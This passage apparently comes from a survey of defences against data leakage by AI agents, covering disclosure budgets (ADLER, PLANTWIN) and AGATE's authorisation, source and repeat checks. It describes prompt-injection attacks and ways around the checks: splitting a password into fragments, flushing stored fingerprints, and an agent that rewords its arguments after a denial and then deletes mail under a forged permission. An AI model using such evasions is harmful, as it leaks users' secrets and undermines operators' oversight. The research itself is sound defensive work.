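Suppose an outsider can receive only answers chosen from a fixed list of $2^b$ options, so that each answer carries at most $b$ bits. After $k$ answers, the number of possible sequences is

$$(2^b)^k = 2^{kb}$$

so the answers reveal at most $kb$ bits. This holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers. If the secret is equally likely to be any of $M$ values, the outsider's chance of guessing it is at most $2^{kb}/M$. The table shows this limit for a six-digit code and yes-or-no answers.

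| Answers | Possible sequences | Highest chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

FIDES's restricted answer types already limit $b$, so a ledger that counted answers would complete the bound. The ledger must count everything the outsider can observe, including refusals. A yes-or-no question that the agent can refuse to answer has three outcomes instead of two.

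Omnigent's 30 points per document have no such unit. An operator could change the points to 300 and the threshold to 500, and the policy would make the same decisions. A score of 60 also doesn't limit what an email can reveal. The email might contain both price lists or nothing from either.

The bound is of little use for free text. A 2,000-character email in a 64-character alphabet could carry 12,000 bits, although most of its words may have nothing to do with the secret. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much the private data changes the text. Its system, ADLER, answers questions and doesn't call tools. A small model on the user's computer reads a private document, while a larger cloud model receives only what the user approves and the answer so far.

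The cloud model proposes probabilities for each next token, and the small model adjusts them using the document. A ledger on the user's computer charges for the size of the adjustment:

$$B_{t+1} = B_t - D(\mu_t \,\|\, \tilde{p}_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the remaining budget, $\tilde{p}_t$ is the probability distribution without the document, $\mu_t$ is the adjusted distribution, and $D$ is a standard measure of how far apart these two distributions are. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. When the budget runs out, the document can no longer influence the answer.

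A six-digit code contains about 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the guarantee limits the chance of guessing the code to 34%. Five yes-or-no answers limit it to 0.003%, although 4 nats is only slightly more than 5 bits. The guarantee is so much weaker because the 4 nats limit an average, so in principle answers could reveal the whole code about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. Reducing the limit to 0.1% would require a budget of 0.006 nats, which leaves the answer almost no room to use the secret.

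The researchers hid codes in documents and asked for them in 48 test questions. ADLER revealed the code in 46 answers with no budget limit and in none with a budget of 4 or 16 nats. The second result is only an observation, because a budget of 16 nats exceeds the information in the code and so does not guarantee that the code stays secret.

The effect of the limit depends heavily on the task. For maths problems whose numbers were private, a small client model with no limit solved 83% when the researchers accepted answers in any common format. With a limit of 16 nats, it solved about 2%. A method that revealed nothing, in which the cloud model wrote a program for the client to run, solved 69%. For questions about documents, the median answer used 10 nats, so a limit of 16 had little effect.

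Budgets also add up across answers. Ten answers about one document at 4 nats each can reveal up to 40 nats, so the ledger has to cover the document and not just the session. A very small charge can help an investigator rule out an answer as the source of a leak. A large charge doesn't prove that the answer contained the secret, because the charge is only an upper limit on what the answer could reveal.

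*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also keeps a budget for each object, but measures it in points. The system lets a cloud model plan work on private files without reading them. The model receives an abstract description of each file, and each field disclosed uses up some of that file's budget. The file's type uses 0.5 points, its role uses 2, and a link to another file uses 3. Describing a price list by these three fields would therefore use 5.5 points.

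Repeating a field uses no more of the budget, which avoids the double counting in Omnigent's score. However, the researchers used their judgement to decide how much of the budget each field uses, and they say that the budget is not "a full information-theoretic guarantee". An experiment without budget limits shows why some limit is necessary. A simulated attacker who knew about the likely files matched a description to the right one of 15 files 94.1% of the time when the description included all the tested fields, and 33.5% of the time when it included only the type. The experiment doesn't show how much the chosen budgets reduce that risk.

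Cutting every budget to a quarter of its size lowered the planning score from 0.801 to 0.513, while cutting budgets to three-quarters made no difference. When budgets carried over across 58 tasks, the overall score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but the coding score fell from 0.753 to 0.520. The budgets for some files had run out, so the planner could learn nothing more about those files.

### Provenance with a ledger of repeated effects

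*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines provenance with limits on permissions and repeated actions. In its opening example, a runbook tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public internet address record. The value is really a server's password, and copying it there lets anyone who controls the address read it. AGATE sits between the agent and its tools and applies several checks to a tool call like this, none of which uses a language model.

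The authorisation check determines whether anyone with authority has permitted the call. An operator can allow a tool in general, or pre-approve certain uses with limits on the recipient, amount, number of uses and time. A person's approval of a call covers only that tool with those exact arguments. By default it lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses. Text in a document that says the user has approved something has no effect.

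The source check looks for copied data. AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of what the agent reads, along with file paths. When a call would send data across a boundary the operator has set, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with those records. If it finds a match, it applies the operator's policy for that source and destination.

The repeat check uses a ledger of targets from earlier calls. A second write to the same file or a second request to the same web address needs approval, even if the content differs. AGATE also blocks a few known dangerous command patterns, such as those that erase logs.

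With suitable settings, the main checks would treat the vendor-review emails as follows.

| Check | Report to the reviewers | Copy to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Covered by a pre-approval for the reviewers' address | New recipient, so approval needed |
| Source | Prices match the vendor documents, but the reviewers may receive them | Prices match, and the address is outside the permitted area |
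| Repeat | First email to this address | First email to this address |

The checks can cover one another's gaps. If an attacker splits a password into four-character pieces, the pieces are too short for the source check to match, but the repeat check would still hold the second request if it went to the same web address as the first. The first piece would already have left, though, and the attacker could avoid the repeat check by sending each piece to a different page on the server.

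If a pre-approval names the reviewers' address, AGATE accepts any call that includes that address among its recipients. The attacker could therefore use the planted line to get their own address added to the reviewers' email, and the source check would have to stop the leak. That check stores at most 20,000 text fingerprints, with up to 512 from each source, and deletes the oldest first, so about 40 long documents are enough to push out the fingerprints of the first one.

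AGATE is especially useful for attribution because each decision record includes the rule, any matching source and the authorisation. If AGATE denied the attacker's email, the record could list the vendor documents and the outside address. If it allowed the email, the record would show which permission covered it, which helps identify who authorised the action. Labels and data links do not show this.

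### What the AGATE tests measured

Zhang and colleagues collected 153 records of attacks they had run on an agent, which had either carried out or refused each one. Some of these attacks failed in the baseline runs, which had no AGATE protection, so 153 is not a detection rate.

The tests of AGATE include 12 scenarios with business tools for jobs such as refunds and messaging. On DeepSeek Harness, agent software in which AGATE can block calls, the number of calls denied depended on which tools the operator had allowed.

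| Tools allowed | Authorisation denials | Data and path denials |
|---|---|---|
| 22 tools | 5 | 23 |
| Only those needed for each scenario | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

These counts show that both kinds of check intervened, but not how many attacks AGATE stopped, because one attack can cause several denials. The researchers also didn't measure how much legitimate work the agent could finish when no tools were allowed.

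An earlier comparison is weak evidence, although its result looks more impressive. In the same 12 scenarios, the agent made the targeted type of call at least once in all 12 on OpenCode, where AGATE only recorded findings, and in 2 on DeepSeek Harness. However, an instruction that delivered the scenario's content reached the agent only on OpenCode, which could explain some or all of the difference.

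One of those two calls shows how rewording can defeat the source check. The user asked the agent to clean up a mailbox and permanently delete messages only if there was standing permission, and a memory file contained a forged permission. AGATE denied a call because its content matched a source, but the agent then changed the arguments and called the deletion tool successfully. The tool was simulated, so no real messages were deleted.

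A stricter authorisation check might have stopped the second call, because approval for one set of arguments doesn't cover another. But if the operator has allowed the tool in general, the source check has to catch every rewording.

The source check also interferes with legitimate work. It issued eight denials across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five came from legitimate reuse of text, two came from files with matching names, and the remaining one correctly applied the operator's rule. An agent may be able to continue after a denial, so the six tasks did not necessarily fail. Still, copying text between files is a normal part of this work, so an operator would need to permit many such transfers in advance.

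AGATE no longer searches fields that merely describe a command. This fixed one source of false blocks and removed four denials in a repair test. The delay that AGATE's checks add to an agent's work has not been measured.

### Why matching replays can miss an event

AGATE also turns its records into a graph that investigators can rebuild later. The researchers ran 63 scenarios twice on each of two platforms, for 252 runs in all. The graphs they rebuilt from the stored events matched those created during the runs for all 63 scenarios on both platforms.

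This shows that AGATE rebuilds its graphs consistently, but not that the graphs are complete. Let $E$ be the stored events and $g$ the procedure that turns events into a graph. The test checks whether

$$g_{\text{replay}}(E) = g_{\text{live}}(E)$$

Both sides use the same events. If AGATE never recorded an email, the email is missing from both graphs, and they still match.

Other results show that such gaps occur. For 53 of the scenarios, the researchers had a list of the stages they expected in the record. They found 334 of the 376 stages (89%) on one platform and 328 (87%) on the other. Some stages were missing because AGATE couldn't observe certain network activity, and others because the agent had refused a step. In a separate test on OpenClaw, an action took effect about 25 seconds after its tool had finished, and the record contained no event for it.

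Checking whether AGATE's records are complete requires a record that AGATE did not create. The researchers did this on OpenClaw by comparing AGATE's records with the platform's own. On the routes that AGATE monitored, all 37 runs and 37 tool calls had a match, although AGATE's records also contained one run that had never happened. In the vendor review, an investigator could compare AGATE's graph with the mail server's log, which would include an email sent by a route that AGATE didn't monitor.
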